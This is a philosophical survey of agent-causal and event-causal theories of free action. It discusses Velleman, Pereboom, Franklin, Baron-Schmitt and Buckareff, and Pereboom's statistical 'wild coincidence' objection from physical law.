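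David Velleman stated the problem in 1992. In what he called the standard story of action, a person wants something and believes that a certain action will help to get it. The desire and belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the person's body to move. Velleman complained that the person is then merely the "arena" for these events. We ordinarily think that a person forms an intention under the influence of reasons and then moves his limbs to carry it out. If his desire, belief and intention cause all of this, there seems to be nothing left for him to do.

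Despite his rhetoric, Velleman did not deny that the standard story describes actions. Clarke stresses that Velleman was concerned with what he called full-blooded action, whereas giving in to temptation may fit the standard story. Velleman also treated the problem as separate from that of free will. Jennifer Hornsby and Steward go further, arguing that the standard story fails as an account of action in general. Steward identifies actions with settlings of questions that were open until then, so on her view a theory without settling cannot include actions.

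Some support for this view comes from what acting feels like. According to Terry Horgan, when you raise your arm and clench your fist, you experience yourself as moving them. You don't first notice a wish and then passively feel it push your arm up. Martine Nida-Rümelin similarly says that raising an arm slowly doesn't feel like observing an intention cause a movement.

These descriptions seem accurate, but we can't learn much from them about what causes the movement. Clarke doubts that experience can support irreducible agent causation over agent causation that consists in causation by events. Water feels continuous when you put your hand in it, but we don't conclude that it isn't made of molecules. Likewise, you may feel that you are moving your arm because you *are* moving it, whatever that consists in.

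### A desire to act on the best reasons

Velleman's solution was to add another mental state to the standard story. He noticed that certain activities seem to belong to the agent and not to any of his competing motives. The agent considers what his motives give him reason to do, compares the strengths of these reasons, and adds his own force to the strongest. Velleman proposed that a single desire, to act in accordance with reasons, drives all of these activities.

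Suppose Leo comes to think that the reasons for honesty are better. His desire to act on the best reasons then strengthens his existing wish to be honest, and together they outweigh his wish to keep his job. This further desire supplies the added force we describe when we say that Leo threw his weight behind honesty. Velleman calls the desire "functionally identical" to the agent, meaning that it does what we ordinarily take the agent to do, so its contribution to the decision counts as Leo's.

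Pereboom objects that this can't work when someone's reasons are equally good and seem so to him. Ralph's desire to act on the best reasons favours neither New York nor Mayberry, so it can't settle where he goes. Yet Ralph just chooses New York, and intuitively he can settle the matter by doing so. If the desire is all there is to Ralph's role as an agent, he can't play that role in this case, where he most obviously has to.

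Pereboom makes the same objection to Ekstrom's earlier theory, in which a person's critically formed preferences play the role of the agent. In an example of Kane's, a businesswoman must either stop to help an assault victim or hurry on to work. Her general preferences might be as evenly balanced as her particular motives, in which case she could still choose, but none of her preferences would settle which option she chose.

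Rigato (2015), in *Reductionism, Agency and Free Will*, raises a different worry, that unfree agents can also identify with their mental states. A dishonest kleptomaniac may not object to the compulsion that makes him steal, but he still doesn't steal freely. This shows that identification isn't sufficient for freedom, but it is less damaging to Velleman, who wasn't trying to give a theory of free will. A libertarian who borrowed his proposal could rule out compulsion separately.

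### Settling whether to step in, and how

Franklin did borrow it, as a working hypothesis, in a 2014 reply to Pereboom. He describes a thief who has reasons both to steal and to refrain, and who comes to think the reasons for refraining are better. If the thief's desire to act on the best reasons then adds its force to his other motives for refraining, he settles at that moment, not beforehand, that he refrains. But since Franklin is a libertarian, he holds that the desire might not have added its force. In that case the thief might have stolen, and no mental state playing the thief's role would have settled that he did.

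Runyan, in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, thinks that Franklin can deal with equally balanced reasons by adding a second desire, the desire to pick one option and stop dithering. This seems too generous to Franklin, because Ralph's desire to pick something may explain why he stops deliberating, but it doesn't favor New York over Mayberry. Pereboom's objection to Velleman's desire applies to this one too.

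Runyan's own objection is that Franklin's thief can't settle *whether* he intervenes. On Franklin's account, the thief settles something only when a mental state that plays his part adds its force. To settle whether that force is added, he needs a second force, and to settle whether the second is added, a third, and so on without end. Since no one could supply an endless series of forces, it isn't up to the thief whether he intervenes. But we blame people for not intervening, as when someone watches a pickpocket at work and says nothing.

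Franklin could say instead that people settle matters whenever they get the opportunity, sometimes through one mental state and sometimes through another. The thief might refrain because he wants to act on the best reasons, or because he just wants to get the choice over with. He would then always intervene when he could, but Runyan argues that the regress returns for *how* he does so. It is undetermined which state adds its force, and the thief could settle this only through a further force. Yet we hold people responsible for how they come to act, including whether they acted from a wish to do what was best.

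Runyan thinks an agent-cause avoids both problems because one action can settle many questions. A woman who buys a train ticket to London by handing over her credit card settles whether and when she buys it and how she pays. If she is a substance that can settle whether her body moves, she settles in the same act whether and how she intervenes.

But an event-causal libertarian can describe the thief in the same way. When his desire adds its force to his other motives for refraining, this one event can count as his settling that he refrains, that he intervenes, and that he does so because he wants to act on the best reasons. Runyan requires a further force behind the thief's intervention, but no further act behind the woman's purchase. Unless there is a reason to treat the two cases differently, the regress looks no worse for events than it was for O'Connor's agent.

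Runyan's discussion contains a better objection that doesn't depend on a regress. When Franklin's thief steals against his better judgement, no mental state that plays the agent's role has settled that he steals. Franklin says the thief still steals voluntarily and for reasons. But if the thief can be responsible for the theft anyway, responsibility doesn't require settling, and Franklin had no need to look for a mental state that does the settling. If responsibility does require settling, the thief isn't to blame.

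Franklin has since come to think that Pereboom's argument fails, but that the intuition behind it supports a different challenge. He calls this challenge the "It Ain't Me" argument in *The Limits of Event-Causal Libertarianism* (2018).

### Why the wider argument is weaker

Pereboom is cautiously sympathetic to the wider argument but doesn't think he needs it. He says his own argument is about responsibility, not agency, because Leo may still exercise agency in making a decision that he doesn't settle.

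He also thinks the wider argument is weaker, because it works only when someone's reasons are equally balanced. A determinist who believes that only events are causes can reply that this rarely happens, since one set of motives is usually stronger and determines what the person does. If the motives are balanced, the person can use some mental equivalent of throwing dice. A libertarian can't give this reply, because she needs decisions to be undetermined whenever they are directly free, including when one option seems clearly better.

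The determinist's answer has a drawback. If Ralph goes to New York because of a mental throw of the dice, he may have settled that he would stop deliberating, but he hardly seems to have settled where he would live. The determinist has to say that action doesn't require settling in such a case. This is easier to accept than the libertarian's equivalent claim, since people sometimes toss a coin when they can't decide, and nobody doubts that they acted.

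Mele asks whether Pereboom, who rejects both kinds of libertarianism, would have any account of agency left if the wider argument succeeded. Pereboom replies that he could adopt deterministic agent causation. On that view the agent does not disappear, because people, as substances, cause their actions, but they are not responsible for them in the sense at issue.

Clarke thinks Pereboom's narrower argument works only if the wider one does, unless Pereboom can explain settling in a way that excludes event-causal theories without begging the question. He isn't optimistic about either, because the wider argument depends on what causation is like elsewhere. We say, for example, that water causes sugar to dissolve. If causation by substances is fundamental everywhere, a "disappearing solvent" argument should be just as effective as one about agents, and we wouldn't need anything special about action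 to show that things are causes. But if the water's dissolving the sugar is really a matter of events, we should presume that Leo's causing his decision is too, unless someone can show that people are an exception.

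## Can a thing, and not only an event, be a cause?

When a bomb explodes and a building collapses, we can say that the bomb, a thing, caused the collapse, or that the explosion, an event, did. Baron-Schmitt (2024), in *Thing causation*, points out that the two almost always go together. Bombs have few notable effects that their explosions don't have, and everything a bomb's explosion causes is also caused by a bomb. This can hardly be a coincidence. On the orthodox view, the explosion is the real cause, and the bomb counts as a cause only because it exploded.

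If the orthodox view is right about all causes, Leo causes his decision only because events involving him cause it, and agent-causal libertarianism is false. But the pairing of bombs with explosions doesn't by itself support the orthodox view. We would equally expect that pairing if the explosion counted as a cause only because the bomb brought the building down by exploding.

### How events replaced things

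For most of the history of Western philosophy, the standard examples of causes were things. Aristotle, for example, calls a father a cause of his child, though he occasionally mentions events such as a raid. Pasnau (2025), in *Who killed the causality of things?*, treats the later move away from this view as a murder mystery.

He finds the weapon in a dispute in Paris in the late thirteenth century. Henry of Ghent held that the will moves itself, and Godfrey of Fontaines replied that nothing can. Suppose that a spark lights a fire and the fire heats some water. If the fire owes its heat entirely to the spark, perhaps it is not really a cause, but only something that the spark's influence passes through. Pasnau calls this the pass-through argument:

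1. A natural thing produces an effect only insofar as something outside moves it.
2. Insofar as something outside moves a thing, that thing has no power of its own to bring anything about.
3. So when a natural thing produces an effect, it is not really the cause.

Godfrey accepted the first premise but not the second, which seems too strong. A fire heats water no matter where its own heat came from, so something can be a cause without being the *first* cause.

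Pasnau argues that Hume, though the obvious candidate, was not the source of the view that only events can be causes. In the *Treatise*, Hume defines a cause as "an object precedent and contiguous to another", and his "objects" include fire, heat and motion. In the later *Enquiry* he often writes of events, but the word could then mean any outcome, and he still defines a cause as an object. Hume did remove an obstacle to treating events as causes. Earlier philosophers thought that a cause must exert real influence, and many doubted that events were real enough to do so. On Hume's account, causation is only a regular sequence that we come to expect, so both events and things can be causes.

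Pasnau blames the shift to event causation on Reid, a leading defender of agents as causes. Reid accepted the pass-through argument for matter and concluded that probably only beings with minds are causes in the strict sense. To leave room for physics, he allowed scientists to call one event the "physical cause" of another when events of the first kind are regularly followed by events of the second, but he insisted that this was an abuse of the word "cause". His follower Dugald Stewart spread the doctrine, and philosophers kept the account of physical causes, the part of the theory Reid cared about least. By the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill could say that he was concerned only with physical causes and need not give an opinion on whether there were any others.

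Pasnau limits this story to philosophy in English, and it relies heavily on a few influential readers of Reid. If it is broadly right, event causation became the orthodoxy without anyone having shown that things can't be causes. Reid's alternative was a world in which only minds do anything, and few people wanted that. The orthodoxy could still be true, but this history supports Whittle (2016), who complains in *A Defense of Substance Causation* that philosophers often reject substance causation by default and argues that they need to do more to defend their position.

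### A cause that was there all along

C. D. Broad gave the best-known argument against things as causes in 1934. Suppose the bomb was in the basement all week and the building collapsed at noon on Friday. The explosion just before noon can account for the timing, but the bomb's existence can't, because the bomb also existed on Thursday. Broad asked how a cause could determine the date of its effect if the cause contained nothing "to which the notion of date has any application". If a complete cause must determine whether and when its effect occurs, a thing can't be a complete cause.

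Baron-Schmitt notes two limits to this conclusion. It applies only to causes that determine their effects, and libertarians deny that anything determines a free decision. Broad also says only that a complete cause must *include* an event, so a thing might still cause something together with events. On Clarke's integrated account, Leo causes the decision together with his recognising the reasons for honesty, an event that happens at a particular time. So the argument about timing doesn't refute Clarke's earlier theory, although he cites Broad among his reasons for doubting that substances can be causes.

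Baron-Schmitt's main reply is that the argument would also rule out respectable theories of event causation. Donald Davidson held that events are causes and that every case of causation falls under a law of nature. On his view, the *truth* that an event of a certain kind occurred at a certain time, together with the law, determines when the effect occurs. The event itself does not. If truths about an event can determine when its effect occurs, then truths about a thing can determine when the thing's effect occurs. For example, the truth that the bomb exploded just before noon, together with facts about the building and the relevant laws, determines that the building collapsed at noon, and the bomb can still be what caused the collapse.

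This reply works for bombs because they bring buildings down by doing something else, namely exploding. It is less useful to O'Connor, who thinks Leo causes his intention directly. Leo doesn't do anything else at noon that could explain why the intention arose then. O'Connor could look for an explanation in Leo's dispositions and surroundings, or he could say that nothing explains why Leo decided at noon and not a minute later.

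The second answer isn't as bad as it sounds. A strontium-90 atom can decay at noon without any event triggering it. An event-causal libertarian may have to say something similar about Leo, since his reasons could have been in his mind for an hour before they caused a decision. If causes can leave open whether their effects occur, it's hard to see why they can't also leave open when those effects occur.

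### Substances and their powers

Even if Broad's objection fails, we need some reason to believe that things are causes. E. J. Lowe, who defended substance causation in *Personal Agency* (2008), suggested that we can define each kind of causation in terms of the other. Roughly, one event causes another when a thing, by doing what it does in the first event, makes another thing do what it does in the second. For example, the explosion causes the collapse because the bomb, by exploding, makes the building collapse. We can also define causation by things in terms of events, and say that the bomb makes the building collapse because its explosion causes the collapse. If both definitions are correct, we can always translate between the two ways of talking, and we can't learn from the translations which kind of causation is more basic.

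Neo-Aristotelians try to settle the question by appealing to causal powers. *Causal powers* (Jacobs 2007) gives the example of electrons, which have the power to repel one another because they are negatively charged. A bomb likewise has the power to destroy a building, and its explosion is the exercise of that power. If causation is the exercise of powers, and things are what have powers, it seems natural to say that things are the causes.

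But a metaphysics of powers can take two forms. On the first, an electron's *having* its charge causes another electron to move away. Since having a charge is a state, this is still event causation in the broad sense, and a person who directly caused an intention would be an exception to the way powers usually work. On the second, the electron itself is the cause, and its charge explains how it can have this effect. Leo's causing an intention would then be an ordinary kind of causation, although his power to do it might be unusual. Jacobs and O'Connor defend agent causation within a metaphysics of powers in *Agent causation in a neo-Aristotelian metaphysics*. They think reasons shape a person's power to form intentions by giving each possible intention some probability.

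Only the first version faces Clarke's objection that agent causation would leave the world with two radically different kinds of causation. O'Connor answers that powers already come in different basic types, and that they may have in common only that each adds to what things can do. Buckareff sides with Clarke. Powers differ in what they do, but Clarke's objection was about a difference in what kind of entity is the cause, and the variety of powers doesn't explain that difference. A neo-Aristotelian who wants to avoid the problem should adopt the second version and say that every cause is a thing.

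Physics may also create a difficulty for the idea that an active thing uses its power on a passive one. In *A Powerful Particulars View of Causation*, Ingthorsson argues that this idea is central to theories based on powers but hard to reconcile with the scientific finding that all interactions are reciprocal. If one electron repels another, the second equally repels the first, so neither is simply the agent. Ingthorsson still accepts that things are causes, but he concludes that compound things are as much processes as substances. If that is true of people, it is harder to say what we add by insisting that Leo, and not a process in him, causes his decision.

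### Quinn's shove

Baron-Schmitt defends causation by things without relying on Aristotelian powers. A thing, in his sense, can be a person or an atom, but also an earlobe, a belt buckle or perhaps a shadow, so it need not be a substance. His theory is compatible with Hume's idea that causation is ultimately a matter of patterns in what happens. (Hobbes, who was no Aristotelian, also thought that bodies act on other bodies.)

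On this theory, causation relates two things and two types of doing:

*A causes B to do β by doing α.*

The bomb (A) causes the building (B) to collapse (β) by exploding (α). A thing can "do" something in this sense without intending it or even being alive, as when a rock slides or the sun sets.

The formula differs from most agent-causal theories in what it treats as an effect. In those theories the effect is an event, such as Leo's coming to have an intention in O'Connor's example. But if only things were causes and only events were effects, no effect could cause anything, so there would be no causal chains. Agent-causal theorists therefore usually accept that events can be causes too. Baron-Schmitt doesn't need to, because the thing affected can be a cause in turn. By exploding, the bomb causes the building to collapse, and by collapsing, the building causes some birds to scatter.

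He then reduces event causation to thing causation by correcting Lowe's first definition. Suppose he waves both hands at his neighbour Abby, but a fence hides one of them, and she waves back because she sees the other. He caused her to wave by waving. By Lowe's definition, both of his waves would then be causes of hers, including the one she couldn't see. The corrected definition is:

*One event causes another just when, for some A, B, α and β, the first event is A's only doing of α, the second is B's only doing of β, and A, by doing α, makes B do β.*

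If α is "waving with the visible hand", only the right wave counts as a cause.

To show that the opposite reduction fails, Baron-Schmitt imagines that he and Quinn are in a temple where the rules forbid rough play. Quinn shoves him hard, and he falls. The shove was both forceful and sacrilegious, but its being sacrilegious had nothing to do with the fall. If there was just one shove, we can't express this difference by saying which event caused which, but we can say that Quinn made him fall by shoving him forcefully and not by shoving him sacrilegiously. The same problem arises for effects. If he fell gracefully because of old gymnastics lessons, Quinn caused him to fall but didn't cause him to fall *gracefully*, although there was only one fall.

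Some philosophers would answer that there were several shoves. Jaegwon Kim distinguishes events by the thing, the property and the time involved, so Quinn's shoving forcefully and his shoving sacrilegiously would be different events. Stephen Yablo distinguishes events at the same place and time by which of their properties are essential to them. But if a priest gasps at the sacrilege, we readily say that the *same* shove caused both the fall and the gasp. Baron-Schmitt adds that phrases like "Quinn's shoving me forcefully" don't seem to refer to events at all, because we can't count what they refer to. We can speak of Quinn's two shoves but not of "Quinn's two shovings me". Jonathan Bennett concluded that such phrases refer to propositions, which are too abstract to cause a fall.

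This is a good argument that facts about which event caused which leave something out, but it is less clear that they leave out the *thing*. Quinn is the same person whether we describe him as shoving forcefully or sacrilegiously, so the types of doing capture the difference, and mentioning Quinn does not. A defender of event causation could perhaps use these types too, and say that the shove caused the fall because it was a forceful shoving. Baron-Schmitt considers a similar proposal and objects that it doesn't help with the graceful fall unless we also say that events cause some facts about other events and not others. That would be a real change to the orthodox view, but someone who finds causation by things mysterious might think it worth making.

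### Does Leo cause anything directly?

Baron-Schmitt tentatively claims that whenever a thing causes something, it does so *by doing something else*. This is the most important part of his theory for free will. Lowe had suggested that raising an arm might be an exception, since you may simply raise it. Baron-Schmitt replies that you raise it by contracting your muscles, even if you don't contract them intentionally.

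This seems to threaten a regress, because contracting your muscles is causing them to contract, so you must do that by doing something else. The regress stops if the last thing in the series isn't a case of causing. Medusa's head turns Atlas to stone by reflecting light into his eyes, and it does that by entering his line of sight, which doesn't consist in causing anything. Exerting a force and undergoing a change are other examples. An electron doesn't pull on the Earth by doing something else, and pulling on something doesn't guarantee that it moves.

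With people, it's hard to know where the series ends. Perhaps you contract your muscles by causing your brain to send them a signal, but Baron-Schmitt doesn't know what comes before that. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman think that people sometimes cause their muscles to contract without doing anything else to bring this about, and Baron-Schmitt accepts that they may be right.

If they are wrong, Leo always causes things by doing something else, and his doing that is an event that also causes them. Chisholm's theory would then be false, since it requires a brain event that the man causes and no event causes. So would O'Connor's, in which Leo alone causes his intention. Baron-Schmitt advises critics of agent causation to object to this idea of direct causation, not to the idea that things can be causes. His own arguments support only the idea that things can be causes, so agent-causal libertarians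 can't use them to defend direct causation.

### Two kinds of cause, neither reducible

Causal pluralists think the argument over which kind of causation is basic rests on a mistake. Steward argues that we can't define causation by things in terms of causation by events, or the other way round. Erasmus Mayr's account of human action likewise treats the agent, a substance, as a cause. Pluralists can accept the ordinary statements that the bomb destroyed the building and that the explosion destroyed it, without treating either as shorthand for the other.

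Pluralism is attractive, but pluralists have to explain why bombs and explosions so reliably have the same effects. Someone who reduces one kind of causation to the other can explain this easily. Steward has at least a partial explanation for actions. She holds that an action is an event, namely an agent's causing of a bodily movement or change. When Leo's telling the truth upsets someone, an event causes the upset, but that event already involves Leo as a cause. A pluralist could try to extend this to bombs by saying that an explosion is a bomb's exercise of its power. The bomb and the explosion would then have the same effects because the explosion is something the bomb does, even though neither kind of causation can be defined in terms of the other.

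Pluralism also makes Clarke's complaint about disunity harder to avoid, since it accepts two kinds of causation from the start. A pluralist can reply that both kinds occur throughout nature, so people are at least not a special case.

### Do Leo's properties do the work?

Buckareff accepts irreducible causal powers but thinks that they count *against* agent causation. When salt dissolves in water, the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve it operate together, and brine results. He thinks people's intentions arise in a similar way, and argues, in effect:

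1. Leo can cause an intention only because he has certain powers, which are properties of his.
2. If so, his intention results from those powers operating together.
3. So his intention results from his powers operating together.

Leo's relevant powers include those that make up his reasons and whatever power O'Connor thinks enables him to form intentions. Buckareff concludes that these properties alone, and not Leo as a substance, produce the intention, though the properties would not exist without him.

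O'Connor would accept the first premise and reject the second. To defend the second, Buckareff adapts an argument of Kim's. If one thing fully produces an effect, nothing else can also produce it, except in unusual cases where each would have been enough alone, as when two bullets hit a victim at once. Leo's case isn't one of these, because he couldn't produce any intention without his powers. So if his powers produce the intention, Leo doesn't also produce it.

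But Leo and his powers need not be competing causes. A woman needs eyesight to see traffic lights, but it doesn't follow that her eyesight sees them and she doesn't. An agent-causal theorist can similarly say that Leo produces the intention by using his power, so there is only one case of causing. Nobody in this debate thinks he could produce it without any powers, so showing that he couldn't doesn't refute agent causation. To show that Leo is redundant, Buckareff first has to show that powers are themselves causes and don't just enable things to be causes.

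Steward (2011) makes a related objection in *Agency, Properties and Causation*. She denies that we always get a fuller and more accurate account of how a substance causes something by looking to the properties that enabled it to do so. In her terms, a property can be causally *relevant*, in that things would have gone differently without it, even though it doesn't produce anything. Buckareff answers with C. B. Martin's point that the whole object isn't at work in every effect it has. A ball makes a round dent because it is round, not because it is red, so its roundness must be doing something that the ball as a whole isn't.

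Martin's point shows that we need properties to explain why a thing has one effect and not another. But Baron-Schmitt's theory explains the difference between force and sacrilege while leaving Quinn as the cause, so properties can be needed in the explanation without being the causes. Neither side has a decisive argument. Buckareff allows that the question is partly empirical, although he thinks the agent-causal theorist has the burden of proof, because the disputed kind of causation is the stranger one.

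### The power to do something or not

Agent-causal theorists often say that people are distinctive in having a *two-way power*, a power either to do something or to refrain. A neutral sodium atom has a one-way power to lose an electron to a chlorine atom. A round ball has a more versatile power, because it rolls on a hard floor and dents a soft surface, but this power is still one-way, since the ball does the same thing in the same conditions. Someone with a two-way power could either act or refrain in *exactly* the same conditions. Lowe, Mayr, Steward and Alvarez all give such powers a central role in action, though Lowe thinks that the will, as a two-way power, isn't a causal power.

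One of Buckareff's two worries about treating two-way powers as basic, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, is that they give reasons too small a role. Defenders of two-way powers say that a person uses the power in the light of reasons, but deny that the reasons activate it. Lowe compares people who want a further explanation to small children who don't know when to stop asking "why?". For Aristotle, by contrast, desire activates a two-way power in one direction or the other. Buckareff thinks the modern view is closer to that of medieval voluntarists such as Henry of Ghent. One of them, William of Auvergne, described the will as a king and reason as a counsellor whose advice the king may ignore.

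His other worry is that a basic two-way power would be a non-physical property. Following Susan Schneider, he argues that anything with such a property would not be a purely physical substance, so defenders of the power are committed to a form of substance dualism. But this form of dualism may only mean that a person is a physical thing that also has a non-physical power. That is still a large claim about nature, though weaker than the claim that people have souls.

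Buckareff proposes instead that a two-way power is *derivative*, a term he takes from George Molnar. A complex thing has a derivative power because of the powers of its parts and the way those parts are related. Baking soda can neutralise acid because of its atoms and the bonds between them, and a person can see because of the powers of the visual system's parts.

Buckareff gives the example of Soren, whose host offers him cherry pie at a dinner party. Soren wants the pie, wants to avoid empty calories, and intends to make up his mind. We can truly say that he has the power to decide either way, but only because he has many one-way powers, some favouring each decision. Buckareff gives such collections of powers a strength between 0 and 1, and Soren's starts at 0.5, favouring neither option. It shifts towards eating the pie, and he decides to eat it, if the pie smells wonderful, but shifts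 towards declining if the pie is old and he is already full.

Alvarez objected that a two-way power can't be just two one-way powers put together. If a one-way power must operate whenever the conditions are right, the agent would do both things at once when the conditions were right for both. Buckareff answers that opposed powers can cancel out, so if they stay evenly balanced, Soren doesn't decide.

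This answers Alvarez, but it is a strange thing to say about Ralph, because his reasons for New York and Mayberry remain evenly balanced and he decides anyway. Many libertarians consider this the most important kind of choice. Buckareff says that his account is compatible with causes that don't necessitate their effects, so Ralph's powers could perhaps produce either decision without anything tipping the balance. But Pereboom will ask what settles which decision they produce. If something always has to tip the balance, and always tips it the same way under the same conditions, Ralph lacks a two-way power in Buckareff's original sense. So the reduction may give a compatibilist everything she wants from two-way powers, but an agent-causal libertarian will think it leaves out the power she was trying to describe.

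### If electrons are causes too

Agent-causal theorists have good reason to want substances to be causes throughout nature. It would make Leo's causing a decision less mysterious, and it would answer the complaint that people are an exception to nature. But then causing things as a substance would no longer set free agents apart, because an electron would do the same when it repels another electron, and nobody thinks the electron acts freely.

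Baron-Schmitt suggests that causation by the agent is necessary for free action but not sufficient. If someone trips and falls on you, for example, they cause you to fall, but not freely. Ned Markosian, who thinks that agent causation is compatible with determinism, holds instead that an action is free if and only if its agent causes it. Baron-Schmitt also suggests that philosophers should stop using agent causation to distinguish free agents from the rest of nature, which is how Reid and Chisholm used it.

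Adding indeterminism isn't enough either. If the decay of a strontium-90 atom is undetermined, and things are causes, the atom may be an undetermined cause of what it emits. Requiring a two-way power would exclude the atom if its only power is to decay. But Steward thinks that other animals have two-way powers too, and we don't usually hold them morally responsible.

The most promising further condition is purpose, which O'Connor already builds into agent-causal power. But being directed at a goal is not enough, since many philosophers of powers think every power is directed at something, as salt's solubility is directed at dissolving. Leo is different because he can have the goal in mind. He can see that telling the truth would keep his friend's trust and that lying might save his job, and he can act for the sake of either.

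Event-causal libertarians can say all of this too, and even accept that things are causes. Using Baron-Schmitt's formula, Franklin could say that Leo, by recognising the reasons for honesty, causes himself to form the intention to tell the truth. Leo would then be a cause in his own right, acting for a purpose. But recognising those reasons still left him able to decide to lie, so Pereboom could again ask what settled which decision he made. To give Leo a kind of control that Franklin's theory lacks, an agent-causal libertarian has to say that Leo can cause an intention directly, and that his power to do so is more than the combined powers of his mental states and the parts of his brain.

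## Does agent causation conflict with physical law and mechanistic explanation?

If a person can cause an intention directly, then something happens in their brain partly because of them and not just because of their mental states and neurons. Critics object that the mechanisms of the brain already explain behaviour, that physical causes leave no room for any others, and that free choices could match the probabilities in physical laws only by an incredible coincidence. An agent-causal libertarian may be able to answer one of these objections but not the others.

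### Neurons and hearts

A mechanistic explanation shows how the organised activity of a thing's parts produces what the thing does. The heart pumps blood because its chambers contract in a certain order while its valves stop blood from flowing back. When Leo tells the truth, cells in his brain fire, signals run along nerves to his tongue and larynx, and muscles contract. Physiologists know much less about what happens when he decides, but a mechanist expects an explanation of the same kind, in which groups of neurons influence one another until one pattern of activity prevails. Such an explanation seems to leave nothing for Leo himself to cause.

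This conclusion is hasty. We can explain how the heart pumps without denying that it pumps. A mechanism also need not be deterministic, since its parts may influence one another with probabilities below one. So an event-causal libertarian can accept a complete mechanistic explanation of Leo's decision, as long as the mechanism includes Leo's reasons and leaves both decisions open.

An agent-causal libertarian can't accept it so easily. If the mechanism explains Leo's decision in the way a mechanism explains pumping, then his making the decision consists in what his parts do, which she denies. On O'Connor's theory, some brain activity leads up to the decision and more follows it, but Leo links the two. A physiologist tracing the mechanism would reach a point where the neurons and their connections didn't fully explain what came next, and a closer look wouldn't help, because the missing cause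 isn't one of Leo's parts.

Agent causation conflicts with the mechanists' hope of explaining human decisions completely, but not yet with any of their findings, because nobody has a complete mechanistic explanation of a human decision. The critic needs a reason to think that the mechanisms behind decisions have no gaps anywhere.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Causal closure would be such a reason. In its usual form, it is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. By itself, this doesn't rule out further causes. Kim therefore added the principle of exclusion, which allows a second cause only in cases like two bullets hitting one victim, each enough to kill.

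Kim aimed his argument at mental causes. If every physical event has a physical cause, he asked, in a passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, "how is a mental cause also possible?" *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* describes this as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, so an event-causal libertarian who thinks that reasons are more than brain events has to face it too. We can also aim it at Leo. Let B be the physical event in his brain that is part of his deciding to tell the truth:

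1. If Leo is an irreducible agent-cause of his decision, he causes B, and he is distinct from all of B's physical causes.
2. If B has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time, unless each would have been enough alone.
4. B is not a case in which each cause would have been enough alone.
5. So Leo is not an irreducible agent-cause of his decision.

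The fourth premise is reasonable, because it would be very odd if every free choice had two complete causes. The others are easier to dispute. Many agent-causal theorists think that Leo is a physical thing, so they can say that he is one of B's physical causes. A defender of Kim will answer that "physical causes" here means neurons or particles. The dispute is then about whether a whole organism can act on its own parts.

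Causal pluralists can question exclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, an event causes something only if the substance that changes in that event also causes it, so a substance and an event can both cause the same thing. But the events that cause B are changes in neurons, so it is clearer on this view that the neurons cause B than that Leo does.

A libertarian can more simply reject closure in this form. If B had a sufficient physical cause, physical events would have determined Leo's decision, and libertarians already deny that free decisions are determined in this way. The critic can retreat to the weaker claim that physical causes fix the probability of B, but must then also revise exclusion to say that when physical causes fix an event's probability, nothing else can help to cause it. This revised principle is much less obvious. If earlier physical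 events give B a probability of 0.32, they ensure neither that it occurs nor that it doesn't, so another cause might seem able to help determine whether it does.

Kim's argument is therefore strong against someone who thinks that Leo agent-causes a decision that physics already determines, but weak against a libertarian. The libertarian still has to explain how an additional cause could operate without changing the probabilities.

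### A match at 32 per cent

Pereboom thinks agent causation can't credibly be reconciled with physical law. He accepts that it is coherent, but argues that our best theories count against it because they imply that physical laws wholly govern what happens in the world, including in brains. If the laws are deterministic, undetermined free choices would have to produce exactly the brain events that the laws already entail, every time. Runyan, in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*, quotes Pereboom as saying that this would involve "coincidences too wild to be believed". Pereboom thinks the same is true if the laws are probabilistic, although libertarians expected probabilistic laws to avoid the problem.

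His example is a class of possible actions, each with a physical component whose probability beforehand is about 0.32. If people face 1,000 independent choices of this kind, the expected number of these actions under the law is 1,000 × 0.32 = 320. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from 320, is √(1,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 15, so the total will nearly always be between 290 and 350. If the agents chose the act 40 per cent of the time, the total would be 400, more than five standard deviations too high. If the law is correct, the probability of a total at least that high is below one in ten million.

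Any single choice is compatible with the law. Pereboom stresses that even a long run of choices with a frequency far from 32 per cent would be logically compatible with it. But such a run would be very good evidence that the law was wrong about these events. So an agent-causal libertarian must say either that free choices match the physical probabilities, which Pereboom calls *reconciliation*, or that they depart from them, which he calls *overriding*.

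Pereboom objects to reconciling agent causation with physical law because an agent-cause is distinct from the factors that incline her to act. However strongly her reasons favour an act, she can refrain at every opportunity. If she settles each choice, she could apparently perform the act 100 times or 900. Yet reconciliation requires her total, and everyone else's, to match what the inclining factors alone made likely. Pereboom calls this "a match of frequencies without an explanation".

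How unlikely this coincidence is depends on what we assume about agent-causes. Suppose, for illustration, that every total from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely. The chance of a total between 290 and 350 would be about 6 per cent. For five kinds of action, each with its own physical probability, the chance of a similar match for all five would be less than one in a million. But nobody knows how likely agent-causes would be to follow one pattern or another, and a believer in agent causation might assume just as confidently that they would usually match the physical probabilities.

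Pereboom doesn't need exact figures, though. The physical law alone leads us to expect 320. Adding a cause that could have produced any total, without explaining why it produced this one, makes the result harder to understand. That is a good reason not to introduce agent-causes to explain physical events, but a weaker reason to believe that there are none. Someone who already believes in them on other grounds, perhaps because she thinks responsibility requires them, may be willing to leave the match unexplained.

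### Departures from the probabilities

Pereboom thinks overriding is the better option for an agent-causal libertarian, but that we have no evidence of the departures it predicts.

Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, accept this option. They argue, much as Pereboom does, that a fixed probability rule leaves no more room for free will than determinism, since the average over many trials has to settle at the value the rule gives. In their model, a person's desires come from her nature, and advice comes from her understanding. A nonphysical freedom of will lets her follow the advice when it conflicts with her desires. Using this freedom would make brain events deviate from the Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum theory. They admit that such deviations would conflict with known conservation laws and would be hard to distinguish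 in practice from neural noise and statistical fluctuation.

The second admission partly answers Pereboom. To detect a shift from 32 to 33 per cent at five standard deviations, a researcher would need about 54,000 choices that all had the same known probability, and nobody can calculate the probability of a decision from the state of a brain. Our failure to notice any departures is therefore weak evidence against them. But the Born rule has succeeded everywhere physicists have tested it, and we would need strong evidence to believe that it fails only when people choose. Nayakar and colleagues say they prefer the libertarian idea of free will because it feels right, which is not strong evidence that the rule fails.

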